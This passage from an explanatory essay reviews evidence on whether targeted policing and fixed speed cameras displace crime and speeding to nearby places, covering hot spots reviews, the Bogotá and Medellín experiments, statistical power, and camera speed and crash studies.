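Another, simpler explanation is that the police had taken many of the people involved off the streets for substantial periods, and some of them had probably been offending in the catchment areas too. Their absence would reduce crime there whatever they believed about patrols. The fall still counts as diffusion, because the policing caused it, but it does not show how offenders behave when they are free to choose between monitored and unmonitored streets. The study can't separate the effect of removing offenders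 from the effect of deterring them.

Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2026) republished the study in a book on hot spots as *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* and kept the conclusion that crime does not simply move nearby, "at least for crime markets involving drugs and prostitution". The qualification is important because the results might have been different at the burglary site, since a burglar has no regular customers to lose by moving and no rival who controls the next street.

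### What the systematic reviews found

Two sites in one city are too few to show how common displacement is, so researchers have pooled results from many places. In 2009, Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that reduce opportunities for crime. They found displacement in 26% of their checks, diffusion in 27%, and neither in the remaining checks, nearly half.

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, these figures come from two reviewers who independently read each of 574 checks and recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. One evaluation could contribute several checks, and a result could be consistent with displacement without proving it. The Center recommends treating the numbers as a general guide. They show that displacement is far from universal, but they give no reason to think that benefits spread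 more often than crime moves.

Such a count also gives equal weight to large and tiny shifts. Guerette and Bowers therefore looked more closely at 13 studies with enough data to compare the size of any displacement with the reduction in the treated area. When displacement occurred, it tended to be smaller than the reduction.

*Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) combined the results of 16 studies of police operations. Crime and disorder fell significantly in the treated areas. The benefits also appeared to spread to nearby catchment areas, but the change there was not statistically significant. The evaluation organization 3ie rates its confidence in the review as low.

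Results were similar in larger areas. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (Telep, Weisburd and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 43 studies of interventions in areas bigger than hot spots, none of which used random assignment. In the 20 studies with enough data to combine, crime fell on average where the intervention took place, with no significant displacement or diffusion overall. This pattern is closer to localized compliance than to spreading benefits.

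The most favourable evidence for diffusion comes from Braga and colleagues, who searched for studies of hot spots policing up to February 2017. They found 65 studies, 27 of them randomized, containing 78 tests. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of the tests. Evaluators had looked for displacement or diffusion in 46 tests, and Braga and colleagues could combine 40 of these. Of the 40, 29 leaned toward diffusion and 11 toward displacement. The pooled effect was a statistically significant 0.086 in favour of diffusion.

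Effect sizes like this one are hard to interpret without a conversion. For studies that reported crime counts, Braga and colleagues compared the change in the treated area with the change in the control area. With A and C again the counts in the treated and control areas, and the sign set so that a fall in crime is positive, the effect size is

d = −(√3/π) × ln[(A1/A0) / (C1/C0)]

If crime falls from 100 to 80 in the treated area and stays level in the control area, the ratio is 0.8 and d is about 0.12. By the same conversion, the pooled effect of 0.132 in the treated hot spots corresponds to about 21% less crime than in the control areas, and the effect of 0.086 nearby corresponds to about 14% less. These percentages are rough because some studies reported their results in other forms, but a "small" effect size can still mean a worthwhile reduction in crime.

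The 40 results vary widely around the average, and by a standard measure 99.8% of that variation is beyond what chance would produce. The two Jersey City sites had some of the largest significant diffusion effects. A foot-patrol experiment in Philadelphia was the only study with a statistically significant displacement effect. Violent crime fell by 23% in the patrolled areas and rose nearby, but the rise was smaller than the fall.

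Different crimes sometimes moved in opposite directions within the same operation. When police in Newark, New Jersey, saturated an area with foot patrols, overall violence also fell on the surrounding blocks and during the hours when the patrols were off duty, but robbery rose in both. In Camden, New Jersey, violent crime, burglary and drug crime fell around the treated area, while vehicle crime appeared to move there. Blattman and colleagues' contrast between profitable crime and violence in Bogotá fits the Newark results well but the Camden results only partly, because burglary fell even though it is also a crime for profit.

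Publication bias may make hot spots policing look more effective than it is. The average effect in the treated areas was 0.200 in journal articles but 0.060 in reports, theses and other unpublished work. When Braga and colleagues corrected for studies that seemed to be missing, the overall average fell from 0.132 to 0.103. Authors and journals may be just as selective about results from the surrounding streets, which the correction doesn't cover. Braga also helped to run three of the studies in the review, and acknowledges that it might be uncomfortable to report findings that contradict them.

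The reviews by Bowers and colleagues and by Braga and colleagues both cover police work in small areas, so they draw partly on the same experiments and are not independent confirmations.

### What "not inevitable" means

The reviewers usually conclude that displacement is not inevitable. Bowers and colleagues call it "far from inevitable", and Braga and colleagues write that focusing on hot spots "does not inevitably lead to crime displacement". They are rejecting the claim that whatever the police prevent in one place must reappear in another. One sound counterexample would refute that claim, and the reviews contain many cases where evaluators looked for displacement nearby and did not find it.

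The conclusion is compatible with some displacement in most programmes and complete displacement in a few. It also does not imply that the offenders have stopped. They may have changed their methods, as many did in Jersey City, or moved outside the area the researchers studied. A non-significant result, such as the one Telep and colleagues report, may mean only that there were too few crimes to detect a change.

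The evidence that benefits spread is weaker than the evidence that most harm stops, and the first doesn't follow from the second. When compliance is localized, harm neither moves to unmonitored places (displacement) nor falls there (diffusion). Of the three reviews that pooled effect sizes, only the one by Braga and colleagues found a significant effect in favour of diffusion.

Most of this evidence also comes from a narrow range of places. Of the 65 studies that Braga and colleagues reviewed, 51 took place in the United States, four each in Britain and Sweden, and one each in Argentina, Australia, Colombia, Denmark, India and Trinidad and Tobago. Evaluators typically looked only one or two blocks beyond the hot spot, so they would have missed crime that moved across town. The catchment area extended only 50 metres in Peterborough, England, and 50 to 100 metres around bus stops in London.

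An experiment in Dallas shows why the size of the area measured matters. Police increased patrols at hot spots in 116 of the city's beats, the areas assigned to patrol officers, and 116 other beats served as the comparison. Crime fell by 21% in the treated hot spots, but crime across the treated beats as a whole did not differ significantly from crime in the comparison beats. The fall may have been too small to show up among the other crime in a beat, or some of the crime may have moved to other streets in the same beat.

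## Whether comparisons of nearby streets can detect displacement

The Dallas result is ambiguous because moved crimes are much harder to detect than prevented ones. Criminologists who expect most harm to stop rather than move point out that evaluators have often searched the surrounding streets and found no rise in crime. People who expect displacement reply that many of those studies were too small to detect a rise.

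### Why small studies can miss moved crimes

Suppose a patrol prevents one crime a month on a street, but the offender commits it on one of 100 nearby streets instead. Total crime is unchanged. But crime on the patrolled street falls by one a month, while crime on each nearby street rises by an average of only 0.01 a month.

Crime counts go up and down by chance, and a change that small is easy to lose among the fluctuations. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher who compares two groups of streets needs roughly

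n = 16 × (s/d)²

streets in each group. Here d is the average effect per street and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the counts vary. If s is 1, the researcher needs 16 treated streets to detect the fall of one crime, but 160,000 nearby streets to detect the rise of 0.01. With 100 neighbours for each treated street, that means an experiment with 1,600 treated streets. Quieter neighbours would help, because their counts vary less. With s at 0.5, 400 treated streets would do. The median study of hot spots policing has fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, according to Blattman and colleagues.

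In *Placed-based interventions, police trust and crime*, Tobón gives a smaller example in which a hot spot's eight crimes all move, one to each of eight surrounding areas. An evaluator would probably report a significant fall of eight crimes and no significant displacement, although the total number of crimes hasn't changed. Tobón recommends studying as many streets as possible and adding up the small effects. Systematic reviews gain statistical power by pooling studies, but Blattman and colleagues think that even the combined evidence can't rule out large increases in nearby crime.

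Crimes may also move beyond the catchment area, since an offender may prefer a street several hundred metres away to the next one over. A larger catchment area would include those crimes, but doubling the radius roughly quadruples the number of streets, which doubles the chance variation in their total.

Finally, crime may move to the control streets, which makes a programme look better than it is. Diffusion causes the opposite error. If crime falls from ten to eight on both a treated street and a control street, the patrol seems to have had no effect. Statisticians call both problems interference between units. Researchers can often avoid them by choosing a few hot spots that are far apart, but not when a city treats hundreds of streets at once.

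### The experiment in Bogotá

A much larger test took place in Bogotá. From 2012 to 2015, 2% of the city's 136,984 street segments, each running from one intersection to the next, accounted for all its murders and a quarter of its other reported crimes. Police patrols spent only about 10% of their time there. A new mayor, Enrique Peñalosa, took office in January 2016 and wanted the police to give such streets more attention. The national government refused to provide more officers, so the city redistributed its existing patrols.

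Blattman and colleagues helped the police choose 1,919 segments and assigned them by lottery. Of these, 756 received extra patrols and 201 received city services, such as street-light repairs and rubbish collection; 75 received both. For eight months, commanders told officers to visit each segment assigned extra patrols at least six times a day, for about 15 minutes a visit. GPS devices recorded an average of 92 minutes of patrol a day on the control segments and 77 minutes more on those assigned extra patrols. Each patrol area had about 130 segments, and no more than two got extra patrols, so each of the others lost only about a minute of patrol time a day.

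The extra patrols in Bogotá did not lead to more arrests, so any effect had to come from people who remained free to offend elsewhere. This makes the experiment a better test of how offenders respond than the Jersey City study, where crime may have fallen partly because the police arrested many offenders.

To look for displacement, the researchers grouped the untreated streets by distance from the nearest treated one: under 250 metres, 250 to 500 metres, and more than 500 metres. They had decided in advance to compare the two outer groups first and, if crime did not differ significantly between them, to merge them into a single control group for the streets within 250 metres. They could also use 77,848 streets within 250 metres that were not in the lottery, which gave them enough power to detect an average change of 0.02 standard deviations.

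Streets in the dense city centre were close to a treated street in almost every possible lottery, and they also had more crime to begin with. In a simple comparison, that existing crime could look like displacement. The researchers therefore weighted each street by the inverse of its probability of landing in its group. Among streets that ended up near a treated one, a street with an 80% chance of doing so got a weight of 1.25, and a street with a 20% chance got a weight of 5.

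Neighbouring streets also tended to be assigned to the same group, so the thousands of streets provided an amount of independent evidence more like that of dozens of clusters. Ordinary significance tests treat every street as separate evidence and would have overstated the precision of the results. The researchers used randomization inference instead. They assumed that the programme had no effect on any street, simulated the lottery thousands of times, and calculated the apparent effect each time. If 8% of the simulated lotteries produce an effect at least as large as the real estimate, the p-value is 0.08.

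### What happened to crime

In the version published in 2021, Blattman and colleagues found no meaningful or statistically significant reduction in crime. Their estimates suggest a modest fall in crime on the treated streets and displacement nearby, especially of property crime. Their confidence intervals rule out a reduction in total crime of more than 2%.

*Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (Carvalho and Guerra, 2025) puts the published estimate of displaced crimes at about 872. Over the 77,848 nearby streets, that is one extra crime for every 89 streets in eight months. An evaluator with 30 hot spots would have had almost no chance of detecting an increase that small.

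The estimates changed considerably between drafts. In the first, *Pushing Crime Around the Corner?* (2017), Blattman, Green and colleagues stated that spillovers outweighed the direct effects. Two later drafts give citywide totals for the eight months, calculated by adding the changes on treated and nearby streets.

| Estimate | September 2018 draft | January 2019 draft |
|---|---|---|
| All reported crime | +1,000 (2.6%) | +800 (2%) |
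| Property crime | +1,384 | +990 |
| Violent crime | −369 | −177 |
| Total reductions ruled out | More than 1–2% | More than 2–3% |

In both drafts, the 90% confidence interval for all reported crime included zero, so neither is strong evidence that the programme increased crime.

The estimated net increase of 800 crimes is also too large for displacement alone to explain. In the 2019 draft, Blattman and colleagues estimated that the programme prevented about 100 crimes on the treated streets, which implies about 900 extra crimes nearby, or nine for every one prevented. Offenders who move may commit more crimes than before if each crime brings in less, but nine times as many is hard to believe. Probably much of the estimated rise is noise, or the direct effect was larger than it appeared.

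The 2% limit also does not rule out a successful programme. In the 2018 draft, control streets averaged 0.743 reported crimes over the eight months. At that rate, the 882 treated streets would have had about 650 crimes without the programme, out of roughly 40,000 in the city. If the programme had halved crime on those streets and displaced none of it, the citywide total would have fallen by only about 1%. So even if no crime was displaced, the interval is compatible with a reduction of about a fifth on the treated streets, the average that Braga and colleagues found in treated hot spots.

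The main evidence for displacement is the difference between streets inside and outside the 250-metre ring, and it is not overwhelming. Blattman and colleagues had set a lenient threshold, p < 0.1, for deciding whether to account for spillovers. In their 2018 draft, they acknowledged that some tests came out almost exactly at that threshold, and that slight changes could have led them to ignore spillovers in their main analysis.

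The streets that received both extra patrols and city services did better. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a summary of the published article, reports a statistically significant 45.6% fall in crime there, while the drafts reported 57%. But there were only 75 such streets, and by chance they had started with more crime than the others, so regression to the mean may account for some of the fall.

### Property crime and violent crime

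The difference between the changes in property and violent crime is more informative than either total. In the 2019 draft, neither the rise in property crime nor the fall in violent crime was statistically significant, but the difference between them was. Blattman and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that homicides and rapes fell by about 5% citywide.

This fits their argument that thieves, unlike brawlers, have a lasting motive. The mayor's office attributed 81% of Bogotá's homicides in 2015 to fights, 12% to contract killings and 5% to violent robberies.

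Blattman and colleagues counted violent robbery as property crime because its motive is economic. They also cite an experiment in Bogotá by Nussio and Norza Cespedes, who publicized the number of arrests at particular places. Reports of economically motivated crimes fell there, but reports of crimes of passion did not. If information about arrests doesn't deter people from crimes of passion, patrols may prevent these crimes by physically interrupting them, not by making people weigh the risk.

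### Replies to the Bogotá findings

Defenders of hot spots policing can reply that the treatment was too weak. Even with the extra patrols, officers were present on a treated street for only about 12% of the day, up from 6%. In a survey, 21% of residents on treated streets said they had noticed more police in the previous six months, compared with 13% on control streets. The city services were weaker still. Contractors cleaned 74 of the 123 streets that needed it and repaired lights on 41 of 47, and residents barely noticed a difference.

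But the patrols were not unusually light compared with those in earlier studies. Officers in Jacksonville, Florida, spent an extra one to two hours a day at hot spots, and the Minneapolis experiment raised patrol time to three hours a day. Light patrolling would also make the reported displacement harder to explain, because offenders who hardly noticed the patrols would have had little reason to move.

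A better reply is that Bogotá tested a different kind of policing. Its officers spent longer on their normal duties, including identity checks, searches and visits to residents. In many American programmes, officers instead raid drug houses, enforce minor rules strictly or work with residents on the causes of a local problem. The Jersey City police did much of this at once. Clearing an abandoned building makes a corner less useful to drug dealers even when no officer is present, whereas an extra patrol affects the corner only while officers are there or offenders expect them.

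The streets differed too, and Blattman and colleagues accept that only a fraction would count as hot spots in American research. The police had replaced about a third of the segments first chosen from crime data, and some of the final 1,919 had few reported crimes. But they found a similar pattern on the highest-crime streets. In the 2019 draft, the estimated reduction in crime on streets at the 90th percentile of earlier crime was roughly 25% for each intervention, though neither result was statistically significant.

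These replies limit how far the Bogotá findings apply to other programmes, but they do not show that the smaller American studies would have detected any displacement that occurred.

### Conflicting analyses of Medellín

Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city, had run a similar experiment a year earlier. Collazos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Hot spots policing in a high-crime environment*, identified 967 hot spots and randomly assigned 384 of them to six months of extra patrols. Patrol time there rose from about an hour a day to at least 105 minutes.

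Tobón, who worked on both experiments, reports that car thefts fell by about 56% in the treated hot spots, while other crimes did not change. Car thefts also fell in nearby hot spots, and by an estimated 11% across the city. The apparent diffusion depends on the method. When Collazos and colleagues allowed for spillovers both within 125 metres and from 125 to 250 metres, they found no statistically significant direct or spillover effects.

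In *Finite-Sample Valid Randomization Tests for Monotone Spillover Effects*, Huang, Li and Toulis (2025) reanalysed the data by counting how many treated streets lay within 225 metres of each control street. They rejected the hypothesis that having more treated neighbours never made a control street worse off. The evidence of harm was strongest in the comparison between having no treated neighbours and having one, and the effect levelled off as the number rose. They interpret this as support for displacement.

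Sadeghpour and Hartman (2026), in *Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings*, reached a different conclusion from the same experiment. They drew circles around the treated and control hot spots, at 50-metre intervals from 50 metres to one kilometre, and compared average crime along them. They found no significant difference at any distance, for total crime or for homicide, assault, vehicle theft and robbery separately. They could not rule out small displacement effects but considered large ones unlikely.

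Both results could be correct because the researchers tested different claims. Huang and colleagues rejected a hypothesis about every control street, which is false if even a few streets became worse. Some of their tests are also especially sensitive to rare but large changes. Sadeghpour and Hartman estimated averages, which might barely change if offenders moved to a few attractive streets and crime rose sharply there.

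The circle method is also weakest close to the hot spots, where displacement seems most likely. Few streets lie exactly on a given circle, so the researchers had to estimate crime there from the surrounding streets. Each hot spot had only about 12 to 14 street segments within 100 metres, and Sadeghpour and Hartman show in simulations that errors in such estimates can be especially large at short distances. The circle method's results are therefore better evidence against widespread displacement across several hundred metres than against displacement to adjacent streets.

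### Roadblocks, robbery patrols and guarded blocks

Carvalho and Guerra studied a different tactic in Fortaleza, Brazil. In 2012 and 2013, the highway police set up 3,423 roadblocks, known as blitzes, around the city. In a typical blitz, five or six officers stopped about 96 vehicles over five to six hours. The police chose the sites to catch traffic offenders and varied them to surprise drivers. Because they were not responding to local crime waves, regression to the mean is less of a problem, but they did not choose the sites at random.

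The researchers divided the city into 2,562 hexagons and each day into four six-hour periods. Violent crime fell by 35% where and when a blitz took place. It rose by 6% immediately afterwards, then fell below its usual level two to three days later, and this drop cancelled out the rise. The researchers found no displacement to areas within 1.5 kilometres.

The finding about distance is weaker than it sounds, because even a complete shift of robberies to nearby streets would have been hard to detect. At night, when most blitzes took place, the average hexagon had 0.012 robberies per six-hour period. At that rate, a 35% fall would prevent about 14 robberies over all 3,423 blitzes. About 56 hexagons fit within 1.5 kilometres of a blitz, and together they would have had roughly 2,300 robberies during the same periods. If all 14 robberies had moved there, the total would have risen by 0.6%, far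 less than it would vary by chance. Blitz sites may have had several times the average crime rate, but the increase nearby would still have been hard to detect.

Uruguay's PADO patrol programme is another test involving robbery. An August 2026 evaluation found that police presence rose by 48% in the targeted areas and robberies fell by 23%, with no detectable rise in robberies nearby. This is a substantial fall in a crime people commit for money. As in Fortaleza, whether the result rules out displacement depends on how large a rise the researchers could have detected.

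Buenos Aires had an unplanned test of much more intensive policing after a bomb attack on a Jewish centre in 1994, when police began guarding Jewish and Muslim institutions around the clock. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky reported in 2004 that car thefts fell by about 75% on the guarded blocks, with no detectable effect one or two blocks away. Blattman and colleagues list this among the studies that found no displacement.

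John Donohue, Daniel Ho and Patrick Leahy later reanalysed the data and argued that the results were also compatible with thieves moving to unguarded blocks. The comparison blocks were in the same neighbourhoods, so a thief who avoided a guarded block might well steal a car from one of them, which would make the guards look more effective than they were. Thefts on the guarded blocks fell so steeply that thieves clearly responded, but the fall doesn't show how many of them stopped stealing cars.

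### Size, distance and type of offence

None of these studies shows convincingly that displacement cancelled a large reduction in crime. Bogotá comes closest to complete displacement, but the reduction on its treated streets was small and uncertain, so even a slight rise on each nearby street was enough to outweigh it. Programmes that cut crime sharply provide a better test because there is more displaced crime to find. The falls of 75% in Buenos Aires and 23% in Uruguay are therefore more useful than Bogotá's estimated 13%, if researchers measure enough of the surrounding area.

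The signs of displacement in Bogotá and Medellín came from within about 250 metres of a treated street. Most earlier evaluators searched one or two blocks, about 100 to 150 metres, which is within that area, so the results don't show whether crime moved further than those evaluators looked. In Bogotá, crime between 250 and 500 metres from a treated street did not differ significantly from crime further away. But the researchers had to treat the most distant streets as unaffected. If some offenders moved to those streets, their crimes would have raised the count in the control group and made displacement look smaller. The Medellín results have the same limitation beyond one kilometre.

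Tobón suggests that the two Colombian cities differed because of the type of offence. Most homicides in Bogotá had no lasting motive behind them, so they did not move. Car thieves in Medellín had a lasting motive, but the profits were concentrated in a few places, so they had nowhere as profitable to go. Bogotá's property offenders had both a lasting motive and many other streets where they could steal.

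This matches the economic model, in which an offender moves only if the next place is nearly as profitable as the last. But Tobón proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and a profit motive alone does not predict displacement. Researchers found no clear displacement of robbery in Fortaleza or Uruguay, although Blattman and colleagues would have classed robbery as property crime. Robberies made up about 95% of the violent crimes that Carvalho and Guerra counted in Fortaleza. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to measure how concentrated the profits from a crime are before the patrols begin, then predict which offences will move.

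## What drivers do before and after a fixed speed camera

Displaced crime was hard to locate in the policing experiments because a robber who avoids one street can choose among hundreds of others. Displaced speeding is easier to locate, because a driver who slows down for a camera and wants to make up the lost time will usually do so on the same road, within the next few kilometres. Researchers can also measure the speed of every passing vehicle there instead of waiting for rare crimes.

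### The V-shaped speed profile

Drivers usually brake shortly before a fixed camera, pass it at their lowest speed and then accelerate, so a graph of their speed against distance forms a V. De Pauw (2015), in *The effect evaluation of traffic safety measures*, summarizes measurements by Liu and colleagues in Nanjing, China. Drivers there braked suddenly 300 to 400 metres before the camera and were back at their original speed 300 to 400 metres past it. The camera had no effect on speed a kilometre away in either direction.

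Drivers often brake before a fixed speed camera and speed up after passing it, which is called the kangaroo effect. Even if they go faster 500 metres after the camera than 500 metres before it, the camera may not have displaced any speeding, because the road may run downhill or have a junction on one side. To detect displacement, researchers need to measure speeds at the same points before and after the camera is installed, and compare the changes with those on a similar road without a camera.

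### Two Flemish motorways

In *Behavioural effects of fixed speed cameras on motorways*, De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues (2014) studied two Belgian motorways with a limit of 120 km/h, at Brasschaat near Antwerp and at Boutersem, where the government installed cameras in November 2011. They recorded speeds for one week about a year before the installation and for another week 10 to 18 months after it. Their five measuring points ran from 3 km before the camera to 3.8 km after it, and high grass hid most of the equipment from drivers. The researchers left out busy periods, when traffic limits a driver's choice of speed, and still had more than 130,000 vehicles at each point in each week.

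Adjusted for the comparison roads, average speed at the cameras fell by 6.4 km/h and the odds of speeding there fell by 80%. Odds are the number of drivers above the limit divided by the number at or below it, so the share of drivers speeding fell by less than 80%. At Boutersem, for example, it fell from 40% to 12%. At each of the other four points, average speed changed by less than 1 km/h.

This looks like localized compliance in almost pure form. But the average combines two quite different results, which De Pauw reports separately.

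| Change in average speed (km/h) | Brasschaat | Boutersem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 km or 2.5 km before the camera | +2.8 | −1.4 | +0.7 |
| At the warning sign, 250 m or 700 m before | +3.0 | −4.3 | −0.7 |
| At the camera | −4.3 | −8.4 | −6.4 |
| 1 km after | +3.1 | −2.6 | +0.3 |
| 3.3 km or 3.8 km after | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

A kilometre past the Boutersem camera, drivers were still going 2.6 km/h more slowly than before it was installed, which is diffusion. At Brasschaat they were going 3.1 km/h faster, which could be displacement. But speeds at Brasschaat rose by about the same amount at both points before the camera, where drivers had not yet lost any time. Something else probably changed on that road between 2010 and 2012 but not on the comparison roads. This explanation is incomplete, because speeds 3.3 km after the camera hardly changed. The last two measuring points were on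 Antwerp's ring road, one of the busiest in Belgium, so traffic there may have followed a different trend.

The results also depend on the choice of comparison road. At the last measurement point on the Boutersem motorway, average speed rose by 1.9 km/h, from 117.1 to 119.0. The table shows no change there because speed rose by the same amount at the comparison site, 15 km from the camera. Boutersem had only one comparison site, and if it was a poor match, the rise could indicate mild displacement.

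Average speeds might also hide a minority of drivers who speed up after the camera to make up for lost time. If many drivers did this, the share of very fast vehicles should rise after the camera even if the average doesn't. At Boutersem, the odds of exceeding 132 km/h were 35% lower than before at 1 km past the camera and 6% higher at 3.8 km. At Brasschaat, they were 15% higher at 1 km past the camera, but they had also risen by 35% at the warning sign ahead of the camera. These figures give little support to the idea that a large group was making up for lost time, although two sites in one country can't settle the question.

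### How far the effect reaches

Amancio, Gadda and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of speed cameras in reducing speed*, reviewed 94 studies published between 1982 and 2024. They could combine results from 13 of them, and found that cameras reduced average speed by 7.6 km/h (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 10.5). This is good evidence that cameras slow drivers down, but it doesn't reliably predict the effect of a particular camera, because the review covers mobile and average-speed cameras as well as fixed ones, and because, by a standard measure, 99.5% of the variation between the 13 results is beyond what chance would produce.

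There is less evidence on the halo effect, the distance over which a camera still lowers speeds. Of the 94 studies, 32 gave a distance of influence, but only ten obtained it from their own results. Most of the others chose a distance to study. For the Flemish motorways, Amancio and colleagues list 3 km before the camera and 3.3 km after it, but these are measuring points where the cameras had little or no effect. Averaging the listed distances would therefore be a mistake.

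Most of the distances researchers measured are a few hundred metres. In Poland, Ziolkowski found that drivers began to slow down 204 metres before a camera and reached a steady speed again 82 metres after it. Chin found an effect over 200 to 300 metres on each side in Singapore, and Bar-Gera and colleagues found one over 800 metres on each side in Israel. Individual drivers vary much more. Fu and Liu reported that taxi drivers in China took from 8 metres to 2.2 km to slow down, and from 10 to 580 metres to speed up again. Drivers usually take less distance to speed up than to slow down, so most of the halo lies before the camera.

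Only 12 of the 94 studies measured speed continuously along the road. Almost all the others measured it at fixed points. If one point is at the camera and the next is a kilometre later, a researcher can't tell whether drivers returned to their usual speed after 100 metres or 900, or whether they briefly exceeded it in between.

### Whether drivers make up for lost time

Amancio and colleagues distinguish the kangaroo effect from "compensation", in which drivers go faster after the camera than they did on the approach. They cite eight studies that found the kangaroo effect and three that found compensation.

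One of the three, *Impact of Speed Limit Enforcement Cameras on Speed Behavior* (Amancio, Gadda and colleagues, 2024), is an earlier study by some of the same researchers. They observed people driving their own cars in Curitiba, Brazil. GPS devices recorded each car's speed every second, and video cameras filmed the driver and the road. To isolate the effect of the speed cameras, the researchers left out trips on which traffic lights, speed bumps or slower cars could have affected the driver's speed. This reduced the sample from 32 drivers and 992 trips to 13 drivers and 116 trips, past 16 cameras on roads with a limit of 60 km/h.

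Average speed was 50.9 km/h in the stretch 100 to 150 metres before the camera, 50.2 km/h within 25 metres of it, and 51.6 km/h in the stretch 100 to 150 metres after it. The researchers interpret the increase after the camera as compensation.

The increase of 0.7 km/h from one side of the camera to the other was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Even this p-value overstates the evidence, because the test treated the roughly 400 speed readings from each stretch as independent. One trip could supply several readings, and all of them came from 13 people.

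The slope of the road is a more serious problem. Of the 116 trips past a camera, 80 were downhill, and drivers on those trips went faster after the camera than before it. On flat roads, drivers went about as fast after the camera as before it. On uphill roads, they were fastest at the camera itself. A car that has travelled another 250 metres downhill may well be going faster whether or not it has passed a camera. The researchers also had no speed readings from before the city installed the cameras. Most of the readings they did have were below the limit, so an increase from 50.9 to 51.6 km/h is hardly a rise in speeding.

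According to the 2026 review's classification, the other two studies also did not compare speeds from before and after installation, so none of the three can show displacement. In Brazil, Oliveira and colleagues found that 40% of drivers were speeding 200 metres past a camera, compared with 33.6% on similar roads without cameras. Authorities tend to install cameras where many people speed, which could explain the difference. In Spain, Gonzalo-Orden and colleagues compared speeds 100 to 150 metres before three cameras with speeds the same distance past them.

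Of the 12 studies that measured speed continuously, only Bar-Gera and colleagues' study also made that comparison. They used data from vehicles passing 22 Israeli cameras over three years. Average speed fell by 7.3 km/h, and the reduction grew over the following year. Amancio and colleagues do not list this study among those that found compensation or the kangaroo effect.

More studies report that speeds also dropped at places away from the camera. The review cites eight of these, and the reductions were smaller than at the camera itself. One of them, by Retting and colleagues, measured the share of drivers on American roads who exceeded the limit by more than 10 mph. According to the Curitiba study by Amancio and colleagues, that share fell by about 70% on roads with cameras and warning signs, by 39% on roads with signs alone, and by 16% on roads with neither. The 16% drop could be diffusion,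 but it could also reflect a general decline in speeding.

### Crashes near the camera and beyond it

In *Speed cameras, section control, and kangaroo jumps*, Høye (2014) combined 63 estimates from 15 studies of speed cameras and found that crashes fell by about 20%, with smaller reductions farther from the camera. Drivers braked and accelerated around cameras, but Høye found no adverse effects on speed or crashes. Crashes sometimes moved to other roads because drivers changed routes, though this did not seem common.

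Høye also found 51% fewer fatal crashes, but warned that regression to the mean may have affected this figure. The finding on kangaroo driving is an average over many sites, so it could miss harm at a few of them.

Tang (2017), in *Do Speed Cameras Save Lives?*, had enough data to examine distance in more detail. Tang matched police accident records with the locations of 2,548 fixed cameras in Great Britain, over 70% of the total, and counted accidents in 100-metre bands up to 2 km on either side. Within 500 metres of a camera, accidents fell by 17 to 39% and deaths by 58 to 68%, depending on the statistical model. Beyond 700 metres, the cameras no longer improved safety. Beyond 1.5 km, collisions, serious injuries and deaths rose slightly, which Tang calls "suggestive" evidence that some drivers speed up after passing the camera.

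The evidence for those increases is weak. Tang estimates effects on four outcomes in 20 distance bands, which makes 80 estimates, and highlights those that are significant at the 10% level. About eight would reach that level by chance even if cameras had no effect. Each band also combines the road on both sides of the camera, although only drivers who have already passed it have time to make up. Tang had no data on speed, so the claim that drivers accelerated is an inference from the accidents.

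Even if the increases are real, they are much smaller than the reductions near the camera. They don't add up to much either, because they are on the 500 metres of road furthest from the camera, which is no more road than the 500 metres closest to it. Small rises around a hot spot can add up because they are spread over many streets. Tang's data can't show whether the increases near cameras continue beyond 2 km.

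Site selection is a greater problem for the estimated benefits near the camera. Under national rules, a site normally needed at least four fatal or serious collisions and eight injury collisions per kilometre in the three years before installation. Many sites would therefore have improved even without a camera. Tang tried to address this by comparing each site with others that received cameras later, which were probably dangerous for similar reasons.

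That accounts for lasting differences between sites but not for the timing of a temporary rise in accidents. Suppose one site gets a camera in 2000 and another in 2002. Accidents at the first may have just peaked, while the second is having the high-accident years that will qualify it for a camera. The first site would then improve compared with the second even if cameras had no effect.

Tang also tried adding 694 sites that met the accident criteria but never received a camera. This reduced the estimated fall in accidents from 22% to 9%, and in deaths from 64% to 53%. Tang thinks the lower figures understate the benefit, because the authorities may have passed over these sites when they expected accidents there to subside. But researchers need sites where accidents subside without a camera to measure regression to the mean, so the lower figure for accidents deserves more weight than Tang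 gives it. However, Tang also found that the cameras' benefits grew in the years after installation, whereas regression to the mean should appear almost immediately.

Crash data from Flanders are less favourable to cameras, but they don't show clear displacement either. At 26 motorway cameras, De Pauw found 33% more injury crashes between 1.2 km before the camera and 200 metres past it, and 17% fewer over the next 4.8 km. If drivers had sped up after the camera to make up for lost time, injury crashes should have risen there. De Pauw attributes the increase around the camera to sudden braking, and rear-end and side collisions did become more common. The cameras may have caused this harm, but not by moving speeding further down the road.

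Crashes that caused only material damage rose by 55% before and at the camera and by 28% after it, but the rise had begun before most of the cameras were working. In the kilometre of road that ends 200 metres before each camera site, these crashes rose from 147 in 2003 to 248 in 2007, when only four of the 26 cameras were working. They hardly changed on the comparison roads over those years. Something other than the cameras probably caused part of the increase.

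De Pauw also studied 65 cameras on smaller highways. Severe crashes fell by 29% within 500 metres of the camera, while those between 500 metres and 1 km away tended to rise. Together with Tang's result, this rise is the best sign of displacement in the crash data. But Tang found an increase only beyond 1.5 km, so the two studies differ on where it occurs.

### Four types of driver

Drivers respond to the same camera in different ways. Corbett and Simon (1999), in *The effects of speed cameras*, conducted 12 surveys in five English police areas in the 1990s, with 6,879 drivers in total. They asked how cameras affected people's speed on a particular road with a 30 mph limit and sorted the answers into four types:

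- Conformers said they had always kept close to the limit. They made up 29 to 54% of the drivers, depending on the survey.
- Deterred drivers (36 to 61%) said they had slowed down along the road because of the cameras.
- Manipulators (3 to 14%) slowed down for the cameras and drove well above the limit everywhere else.
- Defiers (1 to 7%) drove well above the limit all along the road.

These shares don't apply to drivers in general, because the researchers selected people by their observed speed to find enough of each type. Corbett and Simon also cite the 1997 Lex Report, in which about a third of a representative sample said they behaved like manipulators and another third said they didn't slow down for cameras.

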